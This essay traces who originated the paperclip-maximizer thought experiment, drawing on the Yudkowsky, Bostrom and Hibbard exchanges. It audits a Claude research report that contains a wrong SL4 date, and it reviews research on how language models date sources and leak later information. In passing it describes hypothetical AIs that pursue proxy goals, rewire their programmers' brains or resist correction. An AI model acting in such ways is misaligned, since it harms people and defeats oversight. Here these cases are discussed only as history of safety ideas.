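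Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as somebody else would. In his example, a machine learns from three pictures of smiles, labelled good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled bad. When it first sees smiley faces, it can easily tell them from human smiles, but nothing in the new pictures determines which group they belong to, and more intelligence does not supply that information. Hibbard answered on 15 June that people agree almost unanimously on what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for matching their judgement would learn to agree too. Yudkowsky had already objected to that design because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

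Yudkowsky's argument is stronger. As he later told Matthew Barnett, a machine can know what people want without wanting it too. Hibbard was right that his article did not specify neural networks and that the draft should have mentioned his newer work. Yudkowsky offered a footnote on the 2004 paper but kept the example because he found the older wording clearer for outsiders.

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore sided with Hibbard, arguing that designers could make the machine check its plans with its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky had answered that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains instead. Loosemore asked why the machine would not have to check that plan too. The question is fair, but his proposal depends on designers getting the checking rule right, which is the same kind of problem.

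In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake. His machine would earn more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited Hutter and the researcher Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem and called the smiley-face argument "moot". But nine years earlier, Hibbard had quoted and rejected the euphoride objection, which is very close to the problem he now admitted. On this point Yudkowsky has a well-documented claim to priority over Hibbard, who had probably forgotten the exchange.

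In both the mannequin message and the paperclip message, a powerful machine fills the world with worthless objects because they score well. The older LessWrong Wiki entry lists an AI that maximizes smiles as a similar thought experiment. Unlike the paperclip message, the mannequin message explains how the machine gets its strange goal. People aim at happiness, but the machine's test for happiness also accepts mannequins. Yudkowsky's 2018 tweet therefore describes his message of May 2003 better than his message of March.

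The match is imperfect because the mannequins are a recognisable distortion of what the designers wanted, while the tweet describes preferences that look random. The designers also chose the measure themselves, so the failure is partly the kind people associate with Bostrom, in which an AI is given the wrong goal. If the idea counts without the paperclips, *Creating Friendly AI* contains an earlier example than either message, an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware.

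### Who has the better claim

| Sense of priority | Better claim on present evidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| First to think of it | Nobody | Private mail, notes or chat logs from 2002 and early 2003 |
| First to write it | Yudkowsky, by 11 March 2003 | A draft by Bostrom with an earlier date |
| First to publish it | Yudkowsky for the bare example, Bostrom for the developed thought experiment | An earlier public message, or an archived draft from Bostrom's site |
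| First to spread it | Probably Bostrom among general readers, Yudkowsky on the early lists | A count of dated mentions that shows where each writer found the example |

Whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom published the paperclip maximizer first depends on what counts as the thought experiment. Yudkowsky's public message came first, but as far as anyone has found, Bostrom was the first of the two to publish the programmers' mistake, the machine that resists correction and the conversion of the earth into factories.

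The claim about who spread the paperclip maximizer is the least certain, because both Yudkowsky and Bostrom kept using the example. Yudkowsky was discussing it on the SL4 mailing list by February 2004 without mentioning Bostrom, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later brought it to a far larger audience.

Bostrom's files could settle when he first wrote about the paperclips. His submission email would give the latest possible date for the finished text, and older drafts might show when the paperclips first appeared. The organisers' call for papers would give the deadline, which is weaker evidence because authors miss deadlines. The three files of "Ethics for Intelligent Machines" are worth finding first, since an outside archive may hold one and searching its text would take a minute.

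Letters between Bostrom and Yudkowsky from the winter of 2002–03 would be the best evidence of whether one got the example from the other. Bostrom joined a chat on SL4's channel on 18 September 2003, about six weeks after his paper went online. A log of the chat could not show who was first, but if anyone asked him where the paperclips came from, his answer would be more than fourteen years closer to the event than Yudkowsky's podcast interview.

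## Language models as judges of date and priority

A LessWrong commenter asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to research the origin of the paperclip maximizer and posted its report. Someone in the discussion had suggested that Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips without explanation in March 2003 because he was referring to Bostrom's paper. Claude dated both texts, considered when Bostrom had written his, and left open who thought of the example first. The report is short, and readers can check most of its claims against the sources.

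### Checking Claude's report

| Claim in the report | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The conference ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003 | Supported by a library catalogue entry for the proceedings |
| Bostrom's home page lacked the paper on 29 July and listed it on 5 August | A sound date bracket, though the report's timeline reduces it to "~Aug 5" |
| Three early captures of the paper are identical, byte for byte | Useful, but only for the months from August 2003 to April 2004 |
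| Bostrom wrote the paper in early to mid 2003, or possibly late 2002 | A reasonable inference from how conferences work |
| Yudkowsky's message of 11 March 2003 is the earliest confirmed public use | Still stands |
| The earliest discussion of paperclips on SL4 dates from June 2004 | False |
| Yudkowsky's intended lesson was inner alignment failure | His later account, presented as fact |
| The two men's different lessons are consistent with independent invention | True, but they are just as consistent with borrowing |

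Claude distinguished the date of writing from the date of publication. It pointed out that Bostrom must have finished the paper some time before the conference, so the March message doesn't settle who had the idea first. This partly answers the suggestion that Yudkowsky was referring to Bostrom's paper, since he could not have read it on Bostrom's site in March but could have seen a draft.

The timeline's date of about 5 August is the latest date in the bracket. The midpoint, 1 August, would be a better guess, though a few days don't matter when the comparison is with a message from March.

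The identical captures are new evidence, and they make it very likely that the web text did not change between August 2003 and April 2004. Claude was right to limit its conclusion to those captures, because somebody edited the page years later.

Claude also failed to notice that the year is wrong when it mentioned that Bostrom cites *Creating Friendly AI* under 2003. The error makes Claude's date of "late 2002" less likely.

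The claim about Yudkowsky's intention depends on a tweet he posted in December 2018, more than fifteen years after the message. The part of the tweet Claude quoted does not include the term "inner alignment". A version of the LessWrong Wiki does use the term, and calls this "the originally intended lesson". Claude may have picked up the claim there, in training or while searching.

The mistake about SL4 is the most serious. On 15 February 2004, Yudkowsky wrote to SL4 about a "paperclip optimization process" and quoted his own earlier message about a mind that turns everything into paperclips. People on the list were therefore discussing paperclips more than three months before Claude's date. The timeline lists June 2004 more narrowly, as the first time an SL4 email discussed the paperclip maximizer as an established concept, which could be true. Claude may have searched for the phrase "paperclip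 maximizer", which the February message does not contain, and described the result too broadly.

Both dates fall after March 2003, so the mistake does not change the order of the two main texts. But Claude also reported searching SL4 and the Extropians archive and finding no mention of paperclips before March 2003. That result is evidence about priority, and the search behind it missed at least one relevant message.

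### Why "nothing earlier" is the weakest finding

A reader can check an early source that a model cites in a minute by opening the link, but can check a claim that nothing earlier exists only by repeating the search. One earlier message that the model missed is enough to refute such a claim. Claude reported that the SL4 archive holds 21,302 messages, but that figure could come from an index page and does not show how many messages Claude opened.

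The rule for missing captures also applies when a model's search finds nothing, with the archive's coverage replaced by *s*, the probability that the search would have found the text if it existed. But a model's search can fail in more ways. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the archive kept the message, an 80 percent chance that the model's tools could open it, an 85 percent chance that the query matched its wording, and a 95 percent chance that the model then recognised and reported it. Multiplying these gives *s* = 61 percent, so an empty search lowers the probability that the message existed from 50 percent to only 28 percent.

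A user can estimate *s* by testing the model on messages already known to exist. If it finds *k* of *n* such messages, a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that it would find another as

*s* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, finding ten out of ten test messages gives an estimated success rate of 92 percent, and finding six out of ten gives 58 percent. Claude failed its only test, the February message, so its estimated rate is 33 percent. At that rate, an empty search lowers the probability that a message exists only from 50 percent to 40 percent. One failure is very little data, and the rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely beforehand. The test messages should also be as obscure as the one the user hopes to find, because any search engine can find a famous message.

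### Date filters that let later pages in

A model asked who first wrote about an idea will often search the web for pages from before a certain date. Researchers use the same method to test how well models forecast. They ask about an event whose outcome is already known and limit the model's search to pages from before the question opened. If the search returns a later page, the model can read the outcome there and appear to have predicted it.

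El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return pages that reveal events after the cut-off. For each of 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they had a model write 10 to 20 search queries and collected about 100 pages through Google's date filter. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. A model scored every page for how much it revealed about later events.

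| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cut-off | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly indicated the outcome | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer away | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people labelled 134 of the pages by hand, and the model's scores matched theirs exactly in 76 percent of cases. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, so although individual scores may be wrong, the overall pattern is probably right.

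The researchers then gave pages to a model, asked it to forecast, and measured its accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, barely better than answering 50 percent, and 0.108 with the pages that revealed the most. All 93 questions in this test had at least one page that gave the answer away, so the gap shows how much leakage can help but doesn't measure its effect on an average question.

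Two of the ways later information got in also occur in archived pages. A missile database first published in 2017 passed a filter set to 2021, although its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. A 2016 article had an old main text but a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. A third page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned Finland's entry into NATO in 2023, so checking the printed date after the search would not have caught it.

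A page can also reveal a later outcome by omitting an event. One question was whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The filter let through a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

About 46 percent of the pages found for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with about 27 percent for questions from 2025. Older pages have had longer to change, so a search limited to pages from before 2004 could return an even higher share of such pages. But many home pages from 2003 have not been edited since, so their main text cannot contain later information.

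*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a search engine may rank old pages using knowledge from after the date in question. This is a particular problem in priority disputes. Bostrom's 2003 paper ranks high today partly because it became famous, while an equally early page that nobody cited may rank too low for a model to retrieve it.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with stronger defences. It filters search results by date, uses a second model to check the remaining pages for later information, restricts the dates its other tools can reach, and blocks the sites that announce outcomes. El Lahib and colleagues instead recommend evaluating models on frozen, time-stamped copies of the web. They did not test this, but it is the better solution for historians. The frozen copy should be the raw main file, because a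 replayed capture can also leak later information.

### Which sources a model chooses

Even without leakage, a model may favour some sources because of their dates. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models by putting invented publication dates on search results. For each query, the model ranked 100 passages. The researchers then dated the top passage 1926, the next 1927 and so on to 2025 for the last, and had the model rank them again. The top ten became newer by 0.8 to 4.8 years on average, depending on the model, and one passage moved 95 places.

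The average effect was small, since completely reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer. Part of the effect also follows from the design, because the top ten began with the ten oldest dates and any reshuffling would have made it newer. The second group of ten could have become older or newer, and it became newer for most models, which is better evidence of a real preference.

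In a second test, the researchers took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, and dated the one a model preferred 1980 and the other 2025. The models changed their choice in up to 25 percent of cases on average. All seven models were GPT-4o or older, or open models of the same period. Larger models were less affected, so current ones may well show a smaller effect.

Models sometimes favour older sources instead. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the papers that models and human authors cite. For five of the six models, the largest gap was in citations that contrast one work with another, where the models chose older papers than people did. For GPT-5.1 the difference was 2.8 years. Whether a model favours new or old sources therefore depends on the task. A user can remove the effect of dates by hiding them while the model decides which passages contain an idea,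 then restoring them to put the passages in order.

The search system also limits what the model sees. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that, among cited pages with a date, 32 percent were less than 30 days old, and 61 percent were for questions about current matters. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that assistants mostly cite pages their search returned, and prefer those from highly ranked sites. A mailing list that one former subscriber hosts on a private site is at a disadvantage in both age and ranking.

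A citation may also misrepresent its source. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6 percent of citations from models with web search distorted the source. If the errors were independent, all three citations behind a conclusion would be faithful only about one time in three. Claude quoted Yudkowsky's message and Bostrom's paper accurately, so its report did better than average on this point.

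### Dating a text by its style

Models can also estimate when someone wrote a text from its language alone, which would help with an undated page. *Chronologic* (2026) trained a model on 66,000 passages, 2,000 from each decade from the 1700s to the 2020s. On passages from 1831 to 1930 that it had not seen, the model's average error score was 16.7 years.

The score compares the whole range of dates that the model considers possible with the true date *y*:

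score = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a date no later than *x*, and the bracketed term is 1 from the true date onward and 0 before it. If the model gives one date with certainty, the score is the error in years. If its estimates were bell curves with the right spread, an average score of 16.7 would mean a standard deviation of about 30 years.

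That is good enough to tell a Victorian passage from a modern one, but not to settle the paperclip dispute, where the two public dates are less than five months apart. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) found that models' performance at dating events fell by at least 27 percent when they had to give the day instead of the year.

Outside evidence is usually a better guide to a web page's date than its writing style. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how models handle questions about time, describes Carbon Date, a 2013 tool that estimates a page's date by combining archive captures, search-engine records, shortened links and the first tweets about the page. The tool is less useful for a page from 1999, since Twitter and most link shorteners did not exist then.

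Models may also interpret old texts using present-day ideas. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), six models tended to overestimate past temperatures from historical descriptions of the weather. The bias largely remained after the researchers removed dates and other signs of the period. A model could similarly read "inner alignment", a much later term, into a 2003 message that mentions only an infinite number of paperclips.

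### What a model remembers, and from when

A model's training data ends at its cut-off date. Although every current model was trained on text from long after 2003, the cut-off matters to the paperclip dispute because it affects which later accounts of the dispute the training data includes. The stated cut-off is a poor guide to which accounts those are.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates when their answers suddenly became worse.

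| Model | Cut-off stated by the developer | Cut-off the model gave when asked | Date at which answers became worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | Late 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024. For the period between them, it still answered many questions but refused nearly half. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer may have trained it in stages. A model asked for its cut-off can give an answer that is wrong by years.

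The cut-off can also differ between kinds of document. The developer of OLMo-2, an open model, gives its cut-off as December 2023, but *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that the model's training text contains no documents from the US central bank's policy committee after November 2022. *Dated Data* (2024) had already described such gaps and traced them partly to web crawls that contain old copies of pages.

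The LessWrong Wiki has given three accounts of who came up with the paperclip maximizer. A model that answers without searching may credit Bostrom, Yudkowsky or both, depending on which copy of the page was in its training data. If the data included all three versions, the model may favour the one that other sites repeated most. Asking several models does not help much if they trained on the same pages.

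One remedy is to tell the model to answer as if the year were 2003. *ExAnte* (2025) tests whether a model obeys such instructions by comparing the facts in its answers with two versions of a Wikipedia page, an archived one from near the chosen year and the latest one. A fact found only in the latest version counts as leakage. Like other uses of archived pages, this test can date knowledge too late, because people may have known a fact for years before anyone added it to Wikipedia.

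### Models trained only on old text

A language model trained only on text from before a certain date cannot repeat later text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tried to build such a model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from books and records dated 1700 to 1913, then asked it and several similar models about 1,744 historical events from before and after the models' training cut-offs.

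One version of TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated 6.2 percent of the events before its cut-off and 0.1 percent (about one in 1,168) of those after it. The second figure is limited evidence that little later material leaked into its training data, because a model that recalls so few of the events it should know would also fail to recall most of the later events that were in that data.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals or other serial publications that began before 1913. The library records gave the year each series started, so volumes printed decades later passed the date filter. A historian would make the same mistake by dating everything that appeared at a web address to its first capture.

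In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report similar trouble with a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. An earlier version correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his laws. The larger model also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues write that such facts can get into the training text through modern documents with wrong dates and modern introductions or footnotes in old books.

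They also found that recent AI systems for turning scanned pages into text sometimes insert modern facts. This is a new risk for historians of AI, because the earliest warnings are in print. Anyone who relies on an AI transcription of a 1951 lecture should check the key sentence against the scan.

Some model families come closer to the period of the mailing lists. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on old Polish texts, mentions ChronoGPT, a series with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The versions for 2002 and 2003 fall on either side of the two paperclip texts. But these models are small, with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). A model of that size is very unlikely to reproduce a phrase that appeared once on a mailing list, so the absence of paperclips from its output would prove almost nothing.

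### Mistakes that archives invite

Models usually read a capture through a tool that turns the page into plain text and may drop the archive's banner, which shows the capture time. If the archive has no capture for the date a model requests, it may supply the nearest one, and the model may then cite the requested date. The text can also contain parts captured at other times, as on the CNN pages that all showed the same headline from July 2016. A model that uses the raw file and records the timestamp in the final address avoids most of these errors.

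A model may also misread the plain-text copies of the LessWrong Wiki's revision history, which run deleted and added words together. One copy describes the paperclip maximizer as "First described bydiscussed in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom". A model that corrects the grammar could credit either man, or both, and cite a real page.

Dates on a page can lead a model to date it too early or too late. The SL4 message of February 2004 has links and a footer from 2013. A model may take the newest date and place the message nine years too late, or it may suspect a forgery. A model can also be wrong when it fills in missing dates. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) combined library records with dates inferred by language models. Inferred dates are fine for sorting thousands of books, but anyone who uses one later should know that a model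 inferred it.

Models also confuse pages they cannot open with pages that do not exist. Many publishers now block the Internet Archive, and some sites refuse requests from AI systems but let people in. A tool may return an error, an empty page or a login form. A careful model reports which of these it got instead of treating all three as "no results".

Finally, a model tends to repeat the account it has encountered most often. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, describes him imagining a powerful system with the task of improving a paperclip factory's output. It then quotes his 2003 paper for what happens next, though nobody in that paper gives the machine this task. Readers who have seen the factory story in many places may take the profile as confirmation, but articles that copy one another add no evidence beyond the first.

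### What models do better

The Extropians and SL4 archives together hold about 277,000 messages. A historian who spent one minute on each would need more than two years of full-time work. A model can read them all, and can reread them with a better question if the first was badly worded.

A text search is better than a language model for finding a word. Someone who downloads both lists and searches for "paperclip" and "paper clip" will find every message that uses either spelling, including the one that Claude missed. Models are more useful for finding an idea whose wording nobody remembers. A historian could ask one to read every message and list any in which a powerful machine fills the world with worthless objects. That should find Yudkowsky's mannequins of May 2003, which a search for paperclips would miss. It might also find the message for which he offered $200, if he remembers the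 idea correctly but not the object.

Language models could also compare copies of archived messages. A model could match each SL4 message against the copies that subscribers kept and list every difference, such as the rewritten addresses of Yudkowsky's institute. Hibbard posted a message to SL4 and several other lists in June 2006 and kept his own copy, so a model could check that message in several places. It would still have to judge how independent the copies are. Two hosts have copies of the Extropians archive, but the footers on both are dated November 2002, so both copies probably come from the same run of the software. Comparing them would therefore reveal an edit that someone made on one host after 2002, but not an error from before then.

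Models could also count and sort dated mentions of the paperclip example to help establish who spread it. *Infini-News* (2026) makes 1.3 billion news articles searchable and gives each a crawl date and a publication date, which usually fall in the same month. A model could read each mention and record whom the writer credited. But the collection leaves out paywalled articles and begins in August 2016, so it can show how the example spread after *Superintelligence* but not before.

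### A procedure for models and their users

The following steps would have prevented most of the errors in Claude's report. A user can paste them into a request, and a historian working without a model can follow them too.

1. **Say what "first" means.** Decide whether the question is who thought of the idea, wrote it, published it or spread it. Decide also which features a text must have to count, such as the word "paperclips" or the conversion of the earth into factories.
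2. **Give a bracket.** Write "between 29 July and 5 August 2003", not "about 5 August". For each end, name the evidence and who or what set the date.
3. **List what was searched.** Name each archive, the period it covers, the exact search terms and the date of the search. Include pages that failed to open and known gaps, such as the missing months of the Extropians list.
4. **Test the search.** Before believing an empty result, check whether the same search finds messages already known to exist.
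5. **Look for an independent copy.** Use the raw file of the capture, then find a quotation or another person's copy. Explain why it is independent, since two sites may hold copies of the same file.
6. **Give a confidence for each step.** Keep what the sources show apart from what the model infers or remembers.
7. **Open the decisive sources.** A person should read every page on which the answer depends, including the messages before and after it in the thread.

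Under these rules, Claude would have replaced its sentence about SL4 with this: "The earliest SL4 message I found that mentions paperclips is from 15 February 2004. It quotes an earlier message, which I have not found. I searched for 'paperclip' and 'paper clip' in one copy of the archive, which somebody has edited since."

The sixth step shows where the doubt lies. Suppose a model concludes that Yudkowsky was the first person to write publicly of a machine devoted to making paperclips. It might break the conclusion down as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

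| Step | Kind of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The message contains the words about paperclips | A surviving copy | 98% |
| He sent it on 11 March 2003 | The message's header and its place in the thread | 98% |
| Neither list has an earlier example | An empty search | 85% |
| Nobody published one elsewhere before then | An empty search of a much larger and less complete record | 75% |

If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of about 61 percent. Better evidence for the message's date could raise that by only about one percentage point. Searching more widely, or finding Bostrom's early drafts, could change it much more.
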